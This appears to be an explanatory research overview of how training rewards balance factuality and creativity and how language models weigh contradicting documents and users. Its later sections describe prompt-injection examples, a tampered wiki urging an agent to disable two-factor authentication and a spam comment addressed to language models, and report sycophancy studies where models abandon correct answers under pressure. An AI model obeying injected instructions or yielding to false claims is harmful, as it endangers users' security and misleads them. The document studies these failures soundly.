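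π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Each answer keeps its old probability as a starting point, and its reward then scales that up or down relative to the others.

Suppose someone asks for an interesting fact about the Great Wall of China, and the model has three possible answers. The first is that the wall is thousands of kilometers long, which is true and well known. The second is that some of the mortar contains sticky rice, which is true but less well known. The third is that an emperor had the wall painted red for his wedding, which is vivid but false. With β = 0.5 and a weight of 1 on each reward in use, the answers have the following probabilities.

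| Answer | F | C | Before training | Factuality alone | Creativity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Sticky rice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Red paint | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The sticky-rice figure in the last column comes from multiplying 0.2 by exp(1.6/0.5), which gives 4.9. The same calculation gives 3.7 for length and 2.2 for red paint, so sticky rice makes up 45% of the total.

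The factuality reward raises the probability of both true answers by the same factor, so "length" stays two and a half times as likely as "sticky rice", and the model becomes neither duller nor more interesting about true things. "Red paint", the false answer, still has a 5% probability because removing it completely would add more to the drift penalty than to the reward. The creativity reward makes "red paint" the most likely answer.

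With both rewards, sticky rice comes first because it is the only answer that earns some of each. The chance of a true answer rises from 70% before training to 80%, and the average creativity score rises from 0.42 to 0.48. But 80% is still below the 95% reached by training on factuality alone.

A developer can reduce that loss by rewarding creativity only when the answer is true, much as the CREATE benchmark gives no credit for a chain with a false link. If the reward is F + F × C, the three answers score 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03. Sticky rice does better than under the simple sum, and red paint does worse than under factuality alone.

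All of this assumes that F measures truth. Mohsin and colleagues point out that reward models learn the preferences of human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A confident story about red paint might therefore score well on factuality too.

### Grading that pays for guesses

Even an accurate grader can reward invention if it treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and saying "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

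A follow-up in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so the guess with a 30% chance of being right now scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. The stated penalty can change with the task, which suits a model that people also use for brainstorming.

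The researchers tested how such scoring affects a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. In every case this cut errors but also lowered plain accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

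This shows the incentive, but not how much of today's guessing it has caused. Benchmarks affect weights indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods developers keep. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score is the training signal.

Models that guess also tend not to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but a reader who relied on hedges to spot errors would miss most of them.

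### Better stories that resemble one another

The drift penalty also affects how varied a model's answers are. In the Great Wall example with both rewards, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 gives the sticky rice answer a probability of 99%, so someone who asked ten times would probably get it every time. Raising β to 2 gives the three answers probabilities of 47%, 25% and 28%, which are close to the model's starting probabilities.

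Papers differ on how far the penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps some probability in the ideal solution, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few of them. But in the example with β = 0.1, the two losing answers share only 1% of the probability, which is a collapse in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, in which case training with a small β can push it towards fewer and fewer valid answers.

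Without any penalty, a reward for correctness neither encourages nor discourages variety. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that any mix of correct answers earns the maximum reward, even if the model always gives the same one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes the model toward fewer distinct answers, and that the penalty only counteracts this.

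Another problem with preference training is that its usual loss needs a winner and a loser for each pair, even if the labeler thought both poems were good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes methods that ease this problem, such as allowing ties or choosing the preferred examples for their variety.

Measurements show that preference training causes only part of the loss in diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model across 15 tasks. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

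One line of models, Think, learned to reason from examples written by two other models. This supervised training removed 62% of the original model's diversity. Preference training removed another 4 percentage points and reinforcement learning restored 4, so Think ended with 38% of the original diversity. The Instruct line, which learned from a broader set of sources, lost 38% in supervised training, then 23 points in preference training and 5 in reinforcement learning, ending with 34%. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

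Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, whose outputs had already narrowed, so the broader data had restored some variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data. The choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

Part of the drop in variety is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers, which also differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this part by looking only at correct responses. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the drop remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

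For fiction, an AI judge preferred the stories of both Think and Instruct to those of the original model more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the original contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while 16 from Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. Think's wording became more varied, so it was telling similar stories in different words. A person who reads one story will prefer Think or Instruct, but an editor who needs 16 different stories might prefer the original. The models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

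### Training for facts or for associations

Developers can also train a model to adjust its balance between fact and invention on request. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for biographies by teaching a model to respond to instructions such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident."

The researchers started with biographies written by Mistral 7B, a small open model, and used GPT-4 to split each one into separate facts. Mistral rated how likely each fact was to be true. The researchers removed facts one at a time, starting with the lowest rated, until the share of remaining facts supported by Wikipedia reached the target. GPT-4 combined those facts into a new text, and the researchers trained Mistral on the resulting biographies. Mistral learned to leave out the details it was least confident about.

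At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only verified facts. The untrained model produced none, even with the same instruction. At the 90% setting, 12.6% of the trained model's biographies met the target, compared with 3.8% for the untrained model given the same instruction. A user who wants 90% accuracy would therefore do better to ask for 100%, since a fully verified biography also meets the lower target. Even so, more than three-quarters of the trained model's biographies failed at the strictest setting.

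The trade-off is that the model gives less detail. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being right, a biography with 10 facts is entirely correct 35% of the time, and one with 30 facts only 4% of the time. However, at the same level of accuracy, the trained model included slightly more facts than the untrained one.

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained in the other direction with a simplified version of the board game Codenames. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the target words on the board and away from the others. "Ocean", for example, would point to "tide", "wave" and "salt". A good clue needs an unusual association, but the result is easy to score. The reward is the share of targets the partner finds, minus the share of non-targets the partner picks, minus the share of guesses that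 aren't on the board. With four targets and four non-targets, if the partner picks three targets and one non-target, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity after this training. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100 in its score for long stories. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80% to 67%, but that is a drop of only four problems out of 30, and its results on the 2025 competition didn't change. It lost 2 points on graduate-level science questions.

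Smaller models showed the opposite pattern. The version with 1.7 billion weights rose from 43% to 57% on the 2024 competition, but its vocabulary fell by half in a test of listing unrelated words. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that a small model earns its reward by solving the easy boards reliably, while a larger one can already do that and gains from exploring. They had no comparison group with a reward unrelated to association, so the game itself may not have caused either result. They also used no drift penalty, and they measured reasoning, not recall of facts. It is still unknown whether a model trained this way would invent more history.

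### Proposing and checking

Most of these methods rely on one set of probabilities, which must be broad enough to include unusual answers but still keep false ones rare. A developer can handle these goals separately by having a model generate answers freely and using another process to choose which ones to keep.

The split helps because recognizing a valid answer is easier than producing one. To give a correct birthday, for example, a model must in effect reject 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for pretrained models. Roughly, a model's error rate when producing answers is at least twice its error rate when classifying them as valid or invalid.

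Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that, with enough tries and a perfect checker to pick out the right answers, the original Olmo model would have done about as well on grade-school mathematics problems as the trained model, Think. On a single try, the original model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%. Given 16 tries, every model in the study produced at least one right answer to 94% or more of the problems.

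In the Great Wall example, a model trained on creativity alone gives the false answer 66% of the time. If a perfect checker discards that answer, 43% of the remaining answers are about length and 57% are about sticky rice. This is a higher share of sticky rice answers than joint training produced, and none are false, but it takes about three drafts for each answer kept. But if the checker misses one in ten false answers, 16% of the final answers are false, three times the rate under factuality training.

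Mathematics comes close to the ideal case. In late 2026, AI models found proofs that passed a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step. The idea behind such a proof can be strange, but the checker would have rejected any invalid step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Checks on ordinary facts are weaker, and some of them work against unusual answers. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard compares two answers from the same model and rewards agreement, but a model seldom gives a rare true answer twice. If the Great Wall model were checked this way before any training, 66% of the answers that passed would be about the wall's length, 24% about red paint and 11% about sticky rice. The share of true answers would rise from 70% to 76%, but the share about sticky rice would fall by almost half. Looking up each claim in a reliable source avoids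 this problem if the source covers the subject.

A story can't be checked by looking up a fact, so the checker is usually a reader or an AI judge. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the judge nearly always preferred the models whose stories were more alike, so keeping only the stories such a judge likes best probably wouldn't restore the lost variety.

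## When should a model change its answer in the light of new input?

Researchers and developers have proposed four ways for a model to respond when a document or user contradicts what it learned in training. It could follow the document, give the answer most likely to be true, report both answers, or respond according to the user's task. The user's task should determine which question the model answers. But when that question is about the world, the model still has to judge how much weight to give the document as evidence. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities, shows what that judgment depends on.

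### Four positions

Shaier and colleagues want relevant documents to override a model's memory. They give the example of medicine, where new treatments often arise, so a system that adapts to its documents may be more useful than one that has memorized a lot. The rule also makes mistakes easy to fix, since a hospital can edit a document far more easily than a model's weights. But it covers only relevant documents. If someone asks for the capital of France and the system retrieves a page about cheese, the model should keep its original answer, even if that answer was wrong. Relevance also doesn't guarantee truth, since a forged announcement is just as relevant as a real one.

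*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes earlier research on "situated faithfulness", which favors weighing a document against the model's own knowledge and following neither blindly. The best argument for this view is that people who ask a question usually want to know about the world, whatever the source of the answer. In many systems a search program picks the documents, and nobody has checked them. But sometimes a model should report what a document says, even if the document is probably wrong. If a lawyer asks what delivery date a contract gives, a model that suspects a misprint must still give the date in the contract.

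Shaier and colleagues summarize a proposal by Neeman and colleagues that a model give two answers, one from memory and one from the context. The reader then sees the disagreement and may know something that resolves it, such as that the document comes from a satirical magazine. This works well when both answers are credible, but it gives a false impression of balance when one is absurd, as in a reply that the capital of France is either Paris or London. Two answers are also awkward for a program that needs a single value to put in a form.

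For Jin and colleagues, whether a model should change its answer depends on the task. They gave five models the same questions and documents under two instructions. In strict mode, the model must answer from the document. In truth mode, they warn the model that the document may be misleading and ask for the factually correct answer.

They also built a method that adjusts the model's next-word probabilities to suit the instruction. The program computes these probabilities from the user's prompt, from a prompt to follow the document, and from prompts that leave the document out. Where the document and memory disagree, it combines them as

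p_final ∝ p_user · (p_doc / p_mem)^λ

A positive λ moves the answer towards the document and a negative one towards memory. Suppose the model gives London 70% and Paris 30% with the user's prompt, 90% and 10% with the document prompt, and 10% and 90% from memory. Setting λ to 0.5 raises London to 95%, while setting it to −0.5 raises Paris to 79%. To set λ, the program starts from a 90% probability of trusting the document in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then adjusts for how confident the model is with the document and without it.

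In truth mode, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights, from 30% to 74% on questions with misleading documents, but lowered it from 86% to 81% on questions with correct documents. If these figures held in ordinary use, the method would raise overall accuracy only where more than about one document in ten was misleading. Public web search results might well be that unreliable on some topics, but a company's own manuals probably aren't.

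The instruction itself made a difference. When the researchers removed the two starting probabilities, accuracy with misleading documents in truth mode fell from 74% to 63%, and the rate of following such documents in strict mode fell from 90% to 83%. The model's confidence in each answer could not fully replace knowing what the user wanted. Most users never say which mode they want, so a chatbot would have to infer it from the request.

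### Rules that developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text, attached files or tool results, and requires models to treat them as information. This rule determines whether a model should obey instructions on a web page, but not whether it should believe the page's claims. A newspaper article can be excellent evidence that a town has a new mayor, even though it has no authority over the model.

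Other rules in the 2025 version do concern belief. OpenAI wants the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, and it tells models not to change their position solely to agree with the user. A model can still change its answer when the user supplies a good source, but insistence alone gives it very little reason to do so.

The same document allows invention in some tasks. It says that if a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, the model should provide them because the user doesn't expect them to be true. In role-play and other creative work, the model should not impose an objective point of view. Whether OpenAI wants the model to tell the truth or accept a premise therefore depends largely on the task.

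OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

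*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, gives more detail. A model should weigh the benefit of using context against risks such as the context being outdated or open to misreading, rather than use it merely because it is available. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. These principles help a model decide when to use a document more than whether to believe it.

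In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions. He calls the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged" and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. Whether a model relies on rules or on good character, it still needs a way to weigh evidence to estimate how likely it is that a particular town has a new mayor.

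### Supposing and believing

Much of the disagreement between the four positions disappears once we separate supposing from believing. Supposing something means reasoning from it for the length of a task, while believing it means relying on it when answering questions about the world. A novelist can suppose that London is the capital of France while writing a book and still believe that the capital is Paris.

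A model that supposes a premise works out P(answer | premise), the probability of an answer if the premise were true. It does not change P(premise), the probability that the premise is true.

Checking only whether a model gives the document's answer can't show whether it believes the document or is just taking its claims as premises. In strict mode, Qwen2.5 gave the document's answer to every question in CounterFact, a set of altered facts, but it would have scored 100% in either case. To find out which, a tester has to ask about the same facts outside the task, where a model that was only supposing will go back to the real ones.

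Whether a model should accept or challenge a premise depends on how its answer will be used, which the wording of a request doesn't always show. A parent might write, "Suppose this medicine is safe at three times the dose on the label. How much should I give my son tonight?" The request is phrased as a hypothetical, but the parent plans to give the medicine to a child. The model should challenge the premise here, although it could accept the same premise in a crime novel.

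### How far one document should move a model

When the question is about the world, Bayes' rule tells a model how much to change its mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the document = odds before the document × P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often such a document would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. A document that would turn up equally often either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the model's answer, however official it looks.

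Suppose a document reports that a town has a new mayor. If it does, the chance of finding such a document is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.02, because newspapers sometimes make mistakes and people sometimes play jokes. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.02, or 45.

The model also needs a starting probability, or prior. If about one mayor in five leaves office each year, and a year has passed since the training cutoff, the prior is 0.2. That makes the odds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of 11.25, which is a probability of 11.25/12.25, or about 0.92. The model should now say that the town has a new mayor. Its memory offers no competing answer to the document's on who the new mayor is, since the training data end before the change.

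Now suppose the model wrongly assumes that almost no time has passed since its cutoff, and so starts with a probability of 0.01. The same document raises this only to 0.31, so the model will probably stick with the old mayor. The table shows how the result depends on how much time the model believes has passed, assuming that one mayor in five leaves each year.

| Time the model assumes since its cutoff | Probability of a new mayor before the document | After the document |
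|---|---|---|
| Less than three weeks | 1% | 31% |
| One year | 20% | 92% |
| Three years | 49% | 98% |

A model can therefore look stubborn when it has weighed the document well but is wrong about the current date. Telling it the date could then help more than telling it to trust newspapers. Explaining why some models make this mistake would require looking at their training.

"The capital of France is London" needs a much lower prior, because France is so unlikely to move its capital there. If the prior is one in a million, a document with the same likelihood ratio of 45 raises the probability to only about one in 22,000, so the model should keep answering "Paris".

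The document is equally good evidence about the mayor and about France, but the two claims were not equally likely before the model read it. So neither "always update" nor "never update" can be the right rule for both.

### What if the numbers are wrong?

Bayes' rule does not correct the probabilities a model starts with, and these may be badly calibrated. For example, if they are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which the model gives a probability of 80% are true.

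Jin and colleagues' method starts with a probability of trusting the document and adjusts it using the model's confidence, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with a likelihood ratio. In truth mode, if the model is three times as confident with the document as without it, the probability rises from 30% to 56%. But this confidence measures how sharply the model favors particular next words, and a clearly written falsehood can make the next word very easy to predict.

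The model's confidence in its memory was also unstable. Jin and colleagues had the model answer each question from memory under three differently worded prompts, then combined the results. When they used only one prompt, accuracy with misleading documents fell from 74% to 55%. They acknowledge that conflicts between memory and documents remain hard to resolve when memory is ambiguous or poorly calibrated.

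A source's reliability is often unknown too. Suppose the report about the mayor comes from an unfamiliar website, which is equally likely to be a proper newspaper, with the figures above, or a content farm that would publish such a story 30% of the time whether or not it was true. The chance of seeing the story is then 0.6 if the mayor has changed and 0.16 if not. The likelihood ratio drops from 45 to 3.75, and the probability of a new mayor drops from 92% to 48%. This is mostly because the chance of seeing the story when the mayor hasn't changed has risen from 0.02 to 0.16.

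These errors matter much more for ordinary news than for absurd claims, which a model can reject using rough estimates. If the model overrates a source tenfold, the true likelihood ratio is 4.5, and the probability of a new mayor should be 53% instead of 92%. If it underrates the source tenfold, the probability that London is the capital of France should still be only about one in 2,200.

### Copies and forgeries

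Several documents that agree may have one origin. In the earlier example, one report of a new mayor raised the model's probability from 1% to 31%. A second report from a reporter who checked independently would multiply the odds by 45 again and raise the probability to 95%. If the second report only reprinted the first, the probability should stay at 31%.

Four independent documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 45, would raise the probability that London is the capital of France from one in a million to about 80%, but forty copies of one such document would leave it near zero. A model should therefore look for signs of copying, such as identical phrases or a shared mistake, instead of just counting documents. Its own memory may not be independent evidence either. If it learned a rumor from a web page and a search then returns the same page, the agreement adds no evidence.

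Forgery is harder to deal with because a forger chooses the text for its effect. A letterhead and a calm official tone are weak evidence if anyone can copy them. The content can still reveal a forgery. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks a model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The wiki would otherwise be a good source, but a real IT department would hardly ever recommend these steps. The model should point out that they contradict normal security practice, say that someone may have tampered with the page, and ask before doing anything.

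Text can even be evidence against its own message. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model sorts blog comments into spam and not spam. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and contains a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. The model should label it spam. Suppose one spam comment in a hundred contained such a note, and only one honest comment in 100,000. The note would then multiply the odds of spam by 1,000. A model that simply followed its context would instead treat the note as evidence that the comment was not spam.

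### From a probability to a reply

What a model should say or do depends on how serious a mistake would be, as well as on how likely a claim is to be true. If a claim that a city has a new mayor is 92% likely to be true, the model can name the new mayor and mention where it got the information. At 48%, it should report both answers and say what would settle the matter, so the proposal to give two answers works best in the middle of the range. If the probability is near zero, the model can correct the claim in one sentence.

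Actions often need more certainty than answers do. KIberblick cites an example from the revised Model Spec in which an AI agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. Suppose the agent is 92% sure that the new details on a bill for €10,000 are genuine. Paying at once means an 8% chance of sending the money to a thief, an expected loss of €800, while asking the user takes a minute.

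## What do models do when a document or a user contradicts them?

Most models accept a single document that contradicts what they learned in training, or at least repeat its answer. They resist more often when the fact is well known, when they have already given their own answer, or when the document is badly put together. Many also give up some correct answers when a user objects without offering evidence.

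For several years, studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow a document that contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts a 2021 study, in which models reportedly ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, with a 2023 study in which they followed one about 96% of the time. He calls this a gap of 49 percentage points, but that figure subtracts the rate of ignoring the passage from the rate of following it. A model that follows the passage 96% of the time ignores it at most 4% of the time, so the gap would be about 43 points. Neither of the original studies summarizes its results as a single rate.

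### Where the two figures come from

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by swapping names. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and they calculated a memorization ratio,

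M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. Replies that give a third answer drop out. If a model answers "Germany" 20% of the time, "Taiwan" 50% and something else 30%, M is 20/70, or 29%, although the model followed the passage only half the time.

The model often gave an answer that was neither the passage's claim nor the correct one. When a passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for example, the model answered "the oiled bird" instead of "the crazy chicken".

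The main model was T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. It went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on questions about news articles. On questions like those in its training, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion. But in one comparison the ratio was 29.5% for questions the model had trained on and only 1.5% for new questions whose answers were not in that training. Much of the tendency to return to the original answer therefore involved answers the model had just been trained on.

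Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used whole passages instead of swapping words. They asked each model a question without giving it any documents, then had it write a background passage for its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One such passage named Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the official government website. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, because the model had no firm answer to contradict.

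The models then had to choose between their old answer, the new one and "uncertain". When they saw two opposing passages and no supporting ones, and "uncertain" replies were excluded, ChatGPT kept its answer on 3.7% of trivia questions from the large PopQA dataset, the closest result to the 96%. GPT-4 kept 8.9% of its answers and Google's PaLM2 kept 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, a small model called Vicuna-7B kept 44.9%.

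Xie and colleagues also tried word swaps on the same models, which often ignored the changes. One edited passage named London as the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. The rest of the passage still pointed to Washington, and such an inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a document. Jeripity Venkata concludes that coherence explains the gap between the two studies. Coherence probably explains much of it, since it made such a difference within the same models. But Longpre and colleagues also used an older kind of model that had trained on many of the test questions, which may have contributed to the gap.

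Some of the switches also corrected mistakes. GPT-4's unaided answers to PopQA questions were wrong 48.7% of the time. In one case, a model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

### When documents disagree with each other

Models resist contradiction much more when a passage in the context supports their answer. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4 kept its PopQA answer 65.4% of the time and ChatGPT 43.0%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems a little harsh. Two conflicting documents that are independent and equally good cancel out, so a reader should return to whichever answer seemed more likely beforehand. By that standard, GPT-4 should have kept its answer more often. However, the supporting passage was only the model's own memory written out, so it added no evidence, though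 a model could hardly be expected to detect that.

The order of the passages affected how often some models kept their answers, which is harder to defend. PaLM2 kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second. For Llama2-7B the figures were 33.3% and 82.8%. GPT-4's rate barely changed. ChatGPT kept 63.3% of its PopQA answers when there were two passages on each side, up from 43.0% with one on each side, but its rate on the reasoning questions stayed almost the same.

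When all the documents support the same answer, models rely little on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a system that read many retrieved passages. When retrieval reliably found passages containing the answer, the memorization ratio was below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another.

Irrelevant documents can also make a model drop its own answer. Xie and colleagues gave models a single passage unrelated to the subject of the question. ChatGPT repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and was uncertain 72.0% of the time. Llama2-7B gave an answer that matched neither its memory nor the question in 92.4% of cases. The researchers regard abstaining as the right response, which makes sense for a system that must answer from its documents, but a person who just wanted to know the answer would have been better off without the passage.

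### One false sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For each question, he wrote one sentence with a false answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film. In the simplest condition, the prompt was that sentence followed by the question. In another, the model first answered the question without seeing the false sentence. He then told it that a new source disagreed, gave it the false sentence and repeated the question.

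The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two columns break down the second condition.

| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Obscure subjects | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
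| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

After a model had answered, fame protected a fact. Each time a subject's page views nearly tripled, the odds that the model would follow the false sentence fell by 31% to 40%. The effect was weakest in Gemini, where it disappeared under some ways of counting replies that gave neither answer. DeepSeek gave such replies about a quarter of the time, so its low figures don't always mean that it stood by its answer. (The paper warns at one point that GPT-5.5 follows false sentences 94.6% of the time even on well-known subjects, but that is its figure for obscure ones.)

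Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop between the first two columns to the model having already committed to an answer. That may be right, but only the second prompt announces that a new source disagrees, which alerts the model to a conflict. When he instead reminded the model of its answer within a single message, without mentioning a new source, Claude still followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. He did not test a prompt that announces the disagreement to a model that hasn't answered yet.

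The instruction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, he told the models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence 100% of the time. Under the second, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the task changes which source a model uses.

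It also casts doubt on what the 99.1% means. A false sentence placed directly before a question looks like a reading exercise, and a model that treats it as one is only supposing that the sentence is true. Claude could still give its own answer with the sentence still in the prompt, so the sentence hadn't made it forget that answer. But the instruction also warned of errors, which gave the model a reason to trust the sentence less. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the change came from understanding the task and how much from the warning.

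The study is otherwise fairly narrow. It has one author, its questions are mostly about films, books and their makers, and the evidence shown to the models is always a single sentence. The author never varied how coherent that sentence was, so his explanation of the older studies depends on their results rather than his own. Some of the sentences were absurd. Llama rejected one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

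The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so in many cases they had no correct answer to give up. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Jeripity Venkata did not check that an answer stayed the same under rewording before treating it as the model's belief. But ignorance can't fully explain the results, because in the single-message version GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about equally often whether its own answer had been correct (98.2%) or wrong (98.3%). Llama followed it less often when its own answer had been correct (56.6%) than when it had been wrong (83.0%).

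### How a user words the claim

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, such as attributing it to an encyclopedia or a brother, or shouting it. They then asked each model two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. A model counted as following the claim only if it rejected Paris and accepted London. The researchers used only facts for which the model answered both questions correctly without the claim, to avoid testing it on facts it didn't know. They analyzed 16 small open models, the largest with about 30 billion weights.

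Across the models, the most persuasive wordings included commands to remember the claim, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals, and talking to the model as if it were a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). The least persuasive included questions, claims that something "might" be true, and reports of what somebody's brother believes.

A careful listener would respond in some of these ways too. The World Factbook is a better source on capitals than a brother, and a speaker who says "might" offers weaker support. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the persuasive wordings, but there the user is inviting the model to play along. Another unpersuasive wording was "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France," which doesn't assert that London is the capital. Responding to the child-directed tone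 has no such justification, because the tone adds no evidence. The results rank the wordings by how consistently they persuaded models, so they don't show how much difference each one made.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often, but Qwen's instruction-tuned models followed them often at every size. Instruction-tuned models usually followed false claims less often than their pretrained versions did. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, however, followed them 18.1 percentage points more often than its pretrained version. The claims came from templates and were all false, so the study can't show whether a model that resists false claims also resists true ones.

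### When the user just objects

A user can also contradict a model without giving it new information. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model abandons a correct answer, or endorses a false one, because the user disagrees. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work that traced sycophancy partly to people's preference for responses that agree with them. It also cites a finding that instruction tuning and larger size increase sycophancy, whereas Du and colleagues' results usually show the opposite pattern. Both could be true if larger models have learned more facts but are also more likely to agree when they are unsure, though neither study tested this.

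UNESCO and University College London presented a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models. At first they only disagreed, then they claimed to be experts, and finally they presented made-up evidence. Every model gave in at some point, and some ended up agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

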